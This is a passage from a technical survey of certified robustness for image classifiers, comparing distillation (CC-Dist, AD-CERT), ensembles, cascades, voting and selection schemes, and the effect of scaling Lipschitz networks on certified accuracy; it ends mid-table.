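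The bound-based methods below split the problem in a similar way, although they do not use this theorem. The teacher provides a target at the unperturbed image, and the IBP bounds limit how far the student's outputs can move.

### Matching features with CC-Dist

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. It compares the networks' features, the activations that enter the last layer. Let h(x) be the student's features and t(x) the teacher's. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to t(x) throughout the ball, so the quantity to minimize would be

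R = max over x′ in the ball of ‖h(x′) − t(x)‖².

Computing this maximum exactly is too hard, but an attack gives a lower bound and IBP gives an upper bound. If IBP puts feature i between lᵢ and uᵢ, then

R ≤ Σ max((lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)²).

Squared distance to a fixed target is largest at one end of an interval, so each term is the larger of the values at the two ends. The sum of these terms is at least R, and can be larger because different features may reach their worst values on different images.

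The two-input network from the first section shows the size of the gap. Its features h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 0.4] and [0.8, 1.2], and the attack that stops at the input (0.5, 0.35) gives the features (0.1, 0.85). Suppose the teacher's features are (0, 1.1). The distillation loss is then 0.0725 at the attack's input, while the true maximum is 0.17 and the IBP bound is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

CC-Dist interpolates between the two bounds by shrinking each interval towards the attacked features:

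lᵢ′ = (1 − α)hᵢ(attacked image) + αlᵢ, uᵢ′ = (1 − α)hᵢ(attacked image) + αuᵢ.

It then uses lᵢ′ and uᵢ′ in the sum above. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a distillation loss of 0.138 and α = 0.01 gives 0.073. The full training loss is

CC-IBP loss + β × distillation loss,

with the same α in both parts. This choice makes the parts consistent, because passing the shrunken intervals through the last layer gives exactly the score differences that CC-IBP uses. With α = 0.5 in the example, the lower end for h₂ minus the upper end for h₁ is 0.825 − 0.25 = 0.575, which is also the average of the attacked difference (0.75) and the IBP bound (0.4).

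De Palma set β to 5 divided by the number of features in all the main experiments. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, increasing β steadily raised standard accuracy and accuracy under attack, but certified accuracy peaked and then fell, much as it does when α becomes too small. The ImageNet64 networks have a wider feature layer, which gives them more features than classes.

### Gains over the undistilled losses

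The table compares CC-Dist with CC-IBP, using averages over six runs and 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and radius | Standard: CC-IBP → CC-Dist | Certified: CC-IBP → CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29% → 81.59 ± 0.15% | 63.51 ± 0.25% → 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32% → 55.18 ± 0.25% | 34.89 ± 0.39% → 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 ± 0.40% → 43.86 ± 0.21% | 26.45 ± 0.24% → 27.61 ± 0.21% |
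| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 ± 0.95% → 28.62 ± 0.94% | 13.56 ± 0.15% → 14.12 ± 0.19% |

The intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet64, the share of correctly classified images that had a certificate fell from 51% to 49%, so certified accuracy rose only because the student classified more images correctly.

The teacher had higher standard accuracy than CC-IBP, and distilling from it with CC-Dist closed a larger share of that gap when the gap was smaller. CC-Dist closed 43% of a 5.9-point gap on TinyImageNet, 21% of an 8.4-point gap on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 16% of a 13.9-point gap on ImageNet64, and only 4% of a 24-point gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma attributes the weak result at 8/255 to the greater difference between teacher and student.

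The same idea works with other losses. For SABR, De Palma computed the feature intervals over the method's small box. MTL-IBP used the same distillation term as CC-Dist, while IBP-R, which is adversarial training with a weak IBP penalty, used only the attacked features. These are the TinyImageNet results, averaged over four runs.

| Loss | Standard: without → with teacher | Certified: without → with teacher |
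|---|---|---|
| SABR | 41.13 ± 0.37% → 43.92 ± 0.25% | 26.46 ± 0.85% → 27.31 ± 0.36% |
| MTL-IBP | 41.20 ± 0.39% → 43.85 ± 0.38% | 26.37 ± 0.18% → 27.26 ± 0.20% |
| IBP-R | 41.10 ± 0.76% → 44.19 ± 0.18% | 25.95 ± 0.66% → 27.02 ± 0.59% |

All three gained about three points of standard accuracy and one point of certified accuracy, although only MTL-IBP's certified gain has non-overlapping intervals. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP improved significantly.

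The confidence intervals reflect only the variation between training runs. De Palma chose each teacher by its student's performance on the test images, which gave CC-Dist an extra setting to tune. CC-Dist also used a higher α than CC-IBP on TinyImageNet (0.005 instead of 0.003), but it still reached 44.08% standard and 27.40% certified accuracy with α = 0.003, so the different α does not explain the gain.

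### Matching probabilities with AD-CERT

Melis and colleagues match the networks' output probabilities instead of their features. Their AD-CERT loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher at the unperturbed image ‖ student at the attacked image) + α × loss on the IBP bounds.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. AD-CERT is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label in the attacked term. The IBP term still uses only the true label.

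Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.8. The first term is smallest when the student's lead at the attacked image is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the gradient with respect to that class's score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so training lowers the score. With an ordinary label, the gradient would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and training would keep raising it. Melis and colleagues argue that the finite target makes the objective smoother, because the student no longer has to push its lead towards infinity.

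On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reached 40.06% standard and 28.19% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues built it on the CTBENCH library, whose version of MTL-IBP reached 35.97% and 27.73%. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certified 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, compared with 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP. These leads in certified accuracy are only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and Melis and colleagues repeated training with several random seeds only at 8/255. Across those seeds, AD-CERT averaged 35.78 ± 0.15% and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05 ± 0.90%. They report no ImageNet64 result.

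### Why the two papers disagree

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist in their own codebase, with the same teachers and settings as AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower than AD-CERT's and 4.6 points lower than De Palma had reported for CC-Dist. Each table cell gives standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | CC-Dist, De Palma | CC-Dist, Melis and colleagues | AD-CERT, same comparison |
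|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% / 70.62% / 64.43% | 81.04% / 69.97% / 59.80% | 79.21% / 68.38% / 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% / 36.40% / 35.05% | 54.32% / 35.69% / 34.55% | 53.49% / 36.46% / 35.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% / 32.30% / 27.61% | 43.79% / 32.66% / 23.57% | 41.38% / 30.68% / 27.68% |

At the two smaller radii, both versions of CC-Dist have nearly the same standard accuracy and accuracy under attack, but they differ in how many robust images the verifier could certify. On TinyImageNet, 4.7% of the images withstood the attack but were not certified in De Palma's experiments, compared with 9.1% in the other version. A higher share of such images is the usual sign that the bounds had too little influence on training.

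Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-Dist may be too strongly regularized because it uses IBP bounds in both of its terms. But such strong regularization should have lowered standard accuracy and narrowed the gap.

The settings are a likelier cause. Melis and colleagues note that α and the ℓ1 multiplier match De Palma's and name the teacher as the main remaining difference, but there are others:

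- **CIFAR-10 at 2/255:** They list a training radius of 1/255, while De Palma trained at 2/255. If that entry is correct, the training bounds covered only half the radius that the verifier later had to certify.
- **TinyImageNet:** They gave the robust loss a weight of 0.7, which apparently left 0.3 for the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. De Palma used no such term after the first epoch. Their attack also searched a region twice as wide as the test radius.

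AD-CERT did well under these conditions, so it may be easier to use with settings inherited from MTL-IBP. CC-Dist probably needed a larger α. The comparison doesn't show what either method can achieve after equal tuning.

The choice of teacher seems to matter less. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues tried four teachers that differed in the type and length of their adversarial training. CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%, and AD-CERT's from 35.21% to 35.84%. They did not repeat this test on TinyImageNet or at 2/255, where the disagreement is largest.

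De Palma's experiment with output probabilities had the opposite result. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, matching probabilities gave 80.61% standard and 63.65% certified accuracy, while matching features gave 81.55% and 64.60%. But the probability-matching version applied the KL term to CC-IBP's mixture of attacked scores and bounds, and kept the ordinary labels in the main loss. These choices make it quite different from AD-CERT, and neither paper shows whether features or probabilities are the better target.

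Careful tuning can improve results as much as distillation does. Kaulen and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP without a teacher and improved both its standard and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by about two points over earlier work. CC-Dist gained 2.6 points in standard accuracy and 1.2 in certified accuracy over CC-IBP, so distillation seems most useful when standard accuracy is the priority. An equally thorough search with a distillation term could show whether the two gains add up.

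### Standard and adversarially trained teachers

CC-Dist uses the teacher's features only at unperturbed images, so a teacher trained without attacks might be good enough. De Palma tested this and several other changes on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with one run each.

| Version | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| CC-Dist, adversarially trained teacher | 81.55% | 64.60% |
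| Standard teacher | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| Teacher's features taken at the attacked image | 81.39% | 64.15% |
| Student's features taken at the unperturbed image | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| Distillation loss without IBP bounds | 81.74% | 64.22% |
| Features from one layer earlier | 80.84% | 63.11% |

The standard teacher raised standard accuracy just as much, but left certified accuracy a percentage point lower than with no teacher. AD-CERT was less sensitive to the choice of teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing its teacher with a standard one lowered certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%.

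A likely reason is that standard networks rely on faint patterns that an attacker can easily change. Suppose one of the teacher's features multiplies the brightness of a pixel by 100. At a radius of 2/255, an attacker can move this feature by 0.78 in either direction. If the student copies it exactly, any valid interval must extend at least that far each way, so the distillation term and the IBP term pull the weights in opposite directions. Adversarial training discourages such features. The verifier may be unable to prove that an adversarially trained teacher's features are stable, but a student can learn to compute similar features with weights that allow tighter bounds.

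Matching a robust teacher on unperturbed images alone does not make a student as robust as the teacher. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained students to match a robust teacher's probabilities on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% accuracy under attack. A student that saw only unperturbed images reached 30.72%, while a student that had to match the teacher while under attack reached 73.62%. At 8/255, the student trained on unperturbed images reached 0.52%. CC-Dist can use the student's unperturbed features without this problem because its CC-IBP term already includes attacked images.

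Leaving IBP bounds out of the distillation term is a reasonable simplification for a first attempt at small radii. The term then needs only the attacked features, which CC-IBP computes anyway, and one forward pass through part of the teacher. On ImageNet64, training the teacher takes about 35% as long as a CC-IBP training run, but the same teacher can be reused in every later run.

### Larger teachers and Lipschitz students

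A stronger teacher did not produce a better student in the one test De Palma reports. PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, reached 50.90% standard accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 47.18% for the CNN-7 teacher, and it also withstood attacks better. But its student reached 43.03% standard and 26.09% certified accuracy, compared with 44.08% and 27.40% for the CNN-7 teacher's student. The larger teacher trained for 30 epochs and the smaller one for 100, so De Palma still hopes that better-trained large teachers will help. The student may also have done worse because CNN-7 cannot easily reproduce the larger network's features, particularly under IBP constraints.

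Distillation did help when both networks were PreActResNet18. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard accuracy rose from 73.40% to 74.01%, and accuracy certified with CROWN bounds rose from 52.88% to 53.63%. CC-Dist requires the two networks to have the same number of features, or an extra layer to convert between them. AD-CERT avoids this restriction because any two classifiers for the same dataset have the same number of output probabilities.

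De Palma leaves distillation into Lipschitz classifiers to future work. The closest example he cites is LipSim, a 1-Lipschitz network that learned from an uncertified teacher to judge how similar two images look. LipSim does not assign classes, so it has no classification accuracy to compare with that of LiResNet or LipNeXt.

A Lipschitz student would probably need a target computed from scaled-down teacher scores. If a teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their scores differ by a margin of log 99 = 4.6. A 1-Lipschitz student with that margin would have a certified ℓ2 radius of 4.6/√2 = 3.2, more than ten times the median radius of about 0.28 that Lai's group measured on CIFAR-100. Dividing the teacher's scores by about 10 before computing the probabilities would give a more realistic target.

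### Certifying a subset of the test images

In the first table of this section, the ImageNet64 student has a certified accuracy of 5.6%, while CC-Dist's average on the full test set is 14.12%. The student's figure is lower because it was measured on only the first 500 images. On all 50,000 images, the same student has a certified accuracy of 13.96%.

The shortfall of 8.4 points is about five times the standard error for 500 randomly chosen images, far too large to be chance. The probable cause is the order of the images. ImageNet64 has 50 test images per class, so if the file lists them class by class, the first 500 cover only 10 of the 1,000 classes. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 images gave too high a figure, 32.6% instead of 27.88%. On CIFAR-10, the results on the subset and the full test set agreed to within 0.3 points.

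Comparing teacher and student is still fair, since both figures cover the same images. But the teacher's 0.0% on ImageNet64 does not show that its certified accuracy on the full test set is zero. The same bias may affect De Palma's extrapolated verification times. To compare settings on a subset, it is safer to draw 500 images at random once and use them for every network.

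## Combining several certified networks

An ensemble uses several trained networks at test time, whereas distillation uses a second network only during training. An ensemble can average the networks' scores, pass an input along until one network certifies it (a cascade), or choose a network for each input (selection). Valid certificates for the individual networks do not automatically give a valid certificate for the combination, and the obvious certificate for cascades turned out to be wrong.

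### Averaging class scores

The mean of several 1-Lipschitz networks is also 1-Lipschitz. If the input moves a distance d, each network's score vector moves by at most d, so by the triangle inequality their average also moves by at most d. The usual certified radius, the margin divided by √2, therefore applies to the averaged scores.

Suppose that two networks put the correct class ahead of the same rival by 0.4 and 0.1. The averaged margin and radius are

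(0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25 and 0.25/√2 = 0.177.

The individual networks have radii of 0.283 and 0.071, so the average lies between them. At 36/255 (0.141), the average certifies an image that the second network cannot. At 72/255 (0.282), it fails to certify an image that the first network can.

Averaging two networks' scores can give a larger certified radius than either network alone if their second-highest-scoring classes differ. Suppose one network gives classes A, B and C the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8. Each has a margin of 0.2 for A. The averaged scores are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the margin rises to 0.5 and the radius from 0.141 to 0.354.

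Averaging can also help over a whole test set when the networks share the same rival class, because nobody knows in advance which network will have the larger margin on a given image. A radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. Suppose an image's margin varies between training runs around a mean of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single network then has a 69% probability of certifying it, and the average of four independent networks has an 84% probability. For an image with a mean margin of 0.15, averaging lowers the probability from 31% to 16%. Averaging therefore raises certified accuracy if more of the borderline images have mean margins above the threshold than below it, which is less likely at large radii.

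*Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (Li, Xin and Zhang, 2021) proves a version of this for training images. Its bound on the certified error counts the images whose mean margin is below the radius plus √(log(n/t)/(2m)), where n is the number of images, m the number of networks and t the probability that the bound fails. With 50,000 images, ten networks and t = 0.05, the extra term is 0.83. Margins in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is almost uninformative. Reducing the extra term to 0.1 would take about 690 networks.

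Averaging has lowered certified accuracy in some experiments. Li and colleagues averaged five large ℓ∞ networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. Accuracy under attack rose from 93.88% to 94.99%, but certified accuracy fell from 93.14% to 92.77%. The average may be more robust than its certificate shows, because the bound doesn't account for any cancellation between the networks.

### Different weaknesses and tighter bounds

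Such cancellation is easy to see with linear bounds. Let δ be a perturbation of at most 0.1 in either direction, and suppose the margins of two networks are at least 0.2 + 3δ and 0.2 − 3δ. Each bound can fall to −0.1, so neither network has a certificate, but the average of the two margins is at least 0.2 for every δ. Averaging the two separate worst cases would give −0.1 and miss the cancellation, and IBP has the same flaw.

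*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) averages the members' outputs in a final linear layer and certifies the ensemble as one network. The certificate also covers a unanimity ensemble, which outputs a class only when all the members agree. If the average favours the correct class throughout the perturbation ball, the members cannot all predict the same wrong class anywhere in it. The reverse does not hold. An attacker may still be able to make the members disagree, in which case the unanimity ensemble gives no answer.

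Networks trained on the same data may share weaknesses, and combining them does little to correct the ones they share. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang et al. (2022) train the ensemble's members to differ. With randomized smoothing, they report higher certified ℓ2 robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than earlier single networks and ensembles.

Ensembles have a second advantage under smoothing, which Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, attribute to lower variance. Suppose that noise with σ = 0.5 gives a network's margin a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The network is right on 84% of noisy copies, so its certified radius is 0.5. If four such networks reacted independently to the noise, averaging them would halve the standard deviation to 0.5 and double the radius to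 1.0. With a correlation of 0.5 between the networks, the radius would be only 0.63. Testing a single network on more noisy copies gives a more precise estimate of the 84% but cannot raise the true rate.

### Cascades and their false certificates

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, arranged certified networks in a fixed order, called a cascade. The cascade tries each network in turn and returns the first certified prediction. If no network can certify the input, it returns the last network's prediction without a certificate. The researchers trained each later network only on images that the earlier ones could not certify. Their best result on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 was a provable error of 36.4%, or 63.6% certified accuracy, which is still within two points of the best results in the previous section.

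In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that these certificates can be false even if every member's certificates are valid. For example, suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and the radius is 1. The first network answers "dog" below 5 and "cat" from 5 upwards, so it can certify inputs below 4 or above 6. The second always answers "cat", so it can certify every input.

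At 4.5, the first network has no certificate, so the cascade returns the second network's certified "cat". At 3.9, only 0.6 away, the first network certifies "dog", so the cascade returns "dog". The second network's certificate covers only that network's answer, so a small change to the input can still make the cascade switch to a different network.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack to find such switches. It is designed to raise one network's confidence in a different class while lowering the confidence of all the earlier networks until they can't certify anything. The table shows five of the 15 cascades they tested, all trained by Wong and colleagues. "Small", "Large" and "ResNet" are the members' architectures.

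| Dataset, radius and network | Best member: standard / certified | Cascade: standard / claimed certified | Cascade under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1, Large | 98.81% / 95.55% | 96.42% / 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3, Small | 85.23% / 56.21% | 65.80% / 65.41% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255, Large | 67.70% / 52.65% | 65.13% / 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, Small | 27.60% / 20.58% | 28.32% / 28.32% | 23.79% |
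| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255, ResNet | 60.70% / 51.65% | 58.69% / 58.65% | 56.68% |

In every row, the cascade's accuracy under attack is lower than its claimed certified accuracy, so some of the certificates must be false. Mangal and colleagues write that accuracy under attack was almost always below the best single member's certified accuracy. Their results show this for seven of the eight MNIST cascades but for none of the seven CIFAR-10 cascades. The CIFAR-10 cascades may be more robust than their best members, but there is no valid proof, and a stronger attack could lower their accuracy under attack.

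### Sound rules for cascades and votes

A cascade can have valid certificates if the rule accounts for switches. Two facts help:

1. If a network certifies a class at some point within ε of x, it must predict that class at x too, because x lies inside the certified ball. A network that already agrees with the cascade's answer at x therefore cannot certify a different class nearby.
2. If a Lipschitz or IBP certificate holds at x for radius 2ε, the same network can certify the same class for radius ε at every point within ε of x.

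The cascade's answer at x is therefore robust at radius ε if one network certifies it at 2ε and every earlier network predicts the same class at x. At any point within ε of x, either an earlier network certifies that class first or this network does. In the example, the rule rejects the input 4.5, where the two networks predict different classes, but accepts 5.5.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) applies similar reasoning, with an enlarged set of perturbations, to a cascade whose members can abstain. Its result bounds the average error over all inputs but does not certify individual inputs.

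If BRONet were the first network in an ImageNet cascade at radius 36/255, it would have to certify images at double that radius, 72/255, where its certified accuracy is almost ten points lower. The later networks would have to make up that difference just for the cascade to match BRONet alone.

Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting instead. The class with the most votes wins, and the result has a certificate if

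certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

A network with a certificate cannot change its vote within the ball. The rule covers the worst case, in which all the networks without a certificate switch to the strongest rival class. With three equally weighted networks, at least two must certify the winning class.

Suppose each of three networks is correct and certified on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two networks succeed on each of 75 images, a majority vote is certified on 75% of the images. If all three succeed on the same 25 images and only one succeeds on each of the other 75, the vote is certified on 25%. The networks therefore need to succeed on different images, but with enough overlap to form majorities.

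In practice, voting has not achieved this balance. The cascade networks overlapped too little, because each had trained on the images its predecessors could not certify. Equal voting among the Large networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 certified 18.07%, while the best member alone certified 52.65%. Mangal and colleagues then trained three Small networks on all the images, changing only the random seed. These networks overlapped too much, and voting raised standard accuracy from 60.86% to 62.79% but lowered certified accuracy from 46.43% to 43.48%.

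With learned weights, one network usually had almost the whole vote. Mangal and colleagues say this ensures the vote does no worse than the best member, but in the second experiment the vote certified only 42.35% of the test images.

### Selecting a certified or an accurate network

ACE, which Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, introduced, combines a small certified network with a large, accurate one, called the core network. A selector decides which of them handles each input:

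output = s(x) × certified network(x) + (1 − s(x)) × core network(x),

where s(x) is 0 or 1. The selector is either a separate network or a threshold on the entropy of the certified network's output, which is low when the network is confident in one class. Unlike the original cascade, ACE also certifies the choice of network. The proof it needs depends on the selector:

| Selector's choice within the ball | What needs a proof |
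|---|---|
| Always the certified network | The certified network's class stays the same |
| Always the core network | The core network's class stays the same |
| Not proved constant | Both classes stay the same, and they are equal |

Only the first case usually gives a certificate. The documentation for eth-sri's *ACE* code advises against trying to certify the core network, because it is typically large and not trained for certification. When the selector is uncertain, there is therefore normally no certificate, even if the certified network is robust at that input. Without certifying the core network, ACE can improve standard accuracy, but its certified accuracy cannot exceed that of its certified network.

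On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues report 90.1% standard and 27.5% certified accuracy for ACE. De Palma's distilled CNN-7 reached 81.59% and 64.43%, so ACE makes sense only where standard accuracy matters much more than certified accuracy. The ACE code also supports TinyImageNet and ImageNet, and can run the certified network at a lower resolution than the core network. Lowering the resolution by block averaging does not reduce an ℓ∞ radius.

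*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents ACES for full-resolution ImageNet, using randomized smoothing for both the selector and the certified network. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. If the selector is uncertain, ACES returns a class only if both networks agree on it, and that prediction has no certificate.

The table shows ACES with a ResNet-50 as the certified network and the more accurate EfficientNet-B7 as the core. Raising the entropy threshold sends more images to the certified network.

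| Entropy threshold | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 1 | Selection of the certified network proved at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1.0 (certified network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.1 keeps two thirds of the certified accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by only 3.4 points compared with the core network alone. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images and a sampling error of about two points. The certificates are probabilistic. The selector and the classifier can both fail, so each gets half of the allowed failure probability.

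A Lipschitz network could act as its own selector without noisy copies. Suppose the system uses BRONet when its certified radius is at least 36/255, and a large uncertified network otherwise. The certified radius falls by at most ε when the input moves by ε, so if an image has a radius of at least 72/255, the system uses BRONet for every input within 36/255 of it. Certified accuracy at 36/255 would be 27.9% instead of 37.6%. A lower threshold would preserve more certificates but send fewer images to the large network.

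A network can also select the settings of a certified classifier. The dual smoothing method of Sun and colleagues uses one smoothed network to pick the noise level for another. Their theorem requires only that the choice stay constant within the certified ball. Picking the noise level adds about 60% to the computation needed for inference. The same framework can also choose between existing smoothed classifiers. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing certified 16% to 20% more images than earlier variable-noise methods at radii from 0.5 to 1.0.

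### Comparing an ensemble with one larger network

Few experiments compare an ensemble with a single network of the same size. Li and colleagues made this comparison for 1-Lipschitz ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used LeNet and AlexNet, two older convolutional designs, rebuilt from units that compute ℓ∞ distances.

| Network | Parameters | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
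| One LeNet | 0.7 million | 40.83% | 31.64% | 29.54% |
| Average of ten LeNets | 7.0 million | 40.89% | 31.38% | 33.42% |
| One AlexNet | 7.7 million | 40.40% | 31.51% | 29.50% |
| One ℓ∞-dist Net | 123 million | 51.04% | 38.22% | 35.17% |

The ensemble's reported certified accuracy is almost four points higher than that of AlexNet, a single network of similar size. It is also higher than the ensemble's own accuracy under attack, which is impossible if both figures cover the same network and images. If the attack result is correct, the gain is at most 1.9 points. AlexNet is also a weak baseline, since it did no better than a LeNet a tenth of its size. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training deeper networks of this type. On CIFAR-100, where the figures are consistent, averaging ten LeNets raised certified accuracy from 7.85% to 10.77%.

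The networks of Wong and colleagues provide the closest comparison for bound-based training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one Large network certified 52.65%, while three Small ones voting with equal weight certified 43.48%. The single network and the ensemble may require different amounts of compute, and at 8/255 a Large network did worse than a Small one.

An ensemble is easier to fit on limited hardware because each member can train separately on a small GPU. Certifying the average with branch-and-bound is harder because the combined network contains all its members' ReLUs. For CNN-7, a fair test would compare the average of four networks with one network of twice the width, which needs about the same amount of arithmetic. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, doubling the width raised certified accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so even a modest gain from averaging would make the ensemble competitive.

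## Predicting what more parameters, data and compute will buy

In the best-measured Lipschitz network, each doubling of the parameters has added one to two points of certified accuracy. Doubling the number of real training images has added about five points on CIFAR-10, but this figure does not apply to generated images or to ImageNet. For bound-based losses, there are too few measurements to forecast the gains from scaling.

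### Width and depth in LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues ran the most systematic scaling experiment, training LipNeXt, their network of orthogonal matrices and shifts, on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Each layer has two square matrices, so doubling the depth or making the layers 1.41 times as wide doubles the parameters. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

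| Parameters | 32 layers, growing width | Width 2,048, growing depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | width 1,024: 40.5% / 22.9% | 8 layers: 30.7% / 22.4% |
| 128 million | width 1,456: 43.5% / 24.5% | 16 layers: 43.5% / 24.7% |
| 256 million | width 2,048: 45.8% / 26.2% | 32 layers: 45.8% / 26.2% |
| 512 million | width 2,896: 48.5% / 28.2% | 64 layers: 47.0% / 26.9% |
| 1 billion | width 4,096: 51.7% / 30.0% | 128 layers: 47.5% / 26.8% |

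Each doubling of model size through width added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, 1.8 on average. The five results lie within 0.2 points of a straight line, with no sign of flattening. The gain from depth shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7 and then disappeared.

Hu's group also compared five networks of different shapes, each with a billion parameters. Certified accuracy was 28.6% with 8 layers, 29.2% with 16, 30.0% with 32, 29.6% with 64 and 28.9% with 128. The 128-layer network has a width of 2,048, so it should be the same as the network in the bottom right of the table, which has only 26.8%. The paper does not explain the 2.1-point gap. If the higher figure is correct, going from 64 to 128 layers adds 2.0 points, as much as widening does.

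The width results are too regular for random variation to explain such a gap, so the two runs probably used different settings. The claim that depth stops helping therefore rests on one doubtful figure. Widening a 32-layer network is still safer, because 32 layers did best among the billion-parameter networks.

The gains on complete datasets are somewhat smaller:

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Parameters | Certified accuracy | Gain per doubling |
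|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 64 to 256 million | 71.2% → 73.2% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 64 to 256 million | 41.3% → 44.1% | 1.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 64 to 256 million | 32.0% → 35.0% | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 1 to 2 billion | 40.3% → 41.2% | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 1 to 2 billion | 21.1% → 22.4% | 1.3 |

Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 rose by 1.3 points, a relative gain of 6.2%, which is close to the 6.4% to 7.6% per doubling on 400 classes. The small gain in points is therefore not clear evidence of a plateau, since the network also certifies fewer images to begin with.

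These rates apply only to LipNeXt. On TinyImageNet, a 1.1-billion-parameter network of SLL layers certified 23.2% of the images, while the smallest LipNeXt, with 64 million parameters, certified 32.0%.

### More parameters or more images

On ImageNet at 36/255, BRONet has 86 million parameters and certifies 40.7% of the images when trained with generated images. The largest LipNeXt has 25 times as many parameters and certifies 41.2% without generated images. Two million generated images may therefore help almost as much as two billion extra parameters, though the two models also differ in architecture.

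The comparison between BRONet and LipNeXt is inconclusive because the networks also differ in architecture and training loss. Generated images may have doubled BRONet's training steps, in which case its run also took slightly more GPU time than LipNeXt's. A fair test would be to train the same network at two sizes, each with and without generated images, for the same number of steps.

LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results at 36/255 come closest to such a test. With real images only, each doubling from 64 to 256 million parameters added 1.0 points, while the doubling from 256 to 512 million added 2.5 points with generated images. Extra parameters therefore seem to help more when there is more data, although the two figures cover different model sizes.

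### What each doubling of the data adds

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They used proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of training. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 5 points with each doubling of the data. A convolutional network and a fully connected one performed about equally well after long training.

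The slope of 5 points per doubling is approximate, but it fits the end points. Their convolutional network certified 62% of the test images when trained on all 50,000 training images. At that slope, the share would fall to 10%, the level expected from guessing, with about 37 training images, which is plausible for ten classes.

The slope cannot stay constant, because certified accuracy cannot fall below guessing or exceed 100%. On CIFAR-100 the curve started almost flat, and on MNIST it flattened near the top. Prach and Lampert describe the whole curve as a sigmoid, so the gain of 5 points per doubling holds only in the steep middle.

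They suggest two reasons for the logarithmic shape. The first is that the prediction for a test image may depend on its k most similar training images. The nth image added to the training set has about a k/n chance of being one of them, and summing these chances over all the images gives a total that grows like log n. The second is that accuracy may depend on the distance to the nearest training image, which shrinks like n^(−1/D), where D is the effective dimension of the data. They estimate D at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the data brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance takes 2²⁸, or about 268 million, times as many images.

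Generated images add much less per doubling. The table gives BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255, as measured by Lai and colleagues.

| Dataset | Real + generated images | Doublings | Certified accuracy | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
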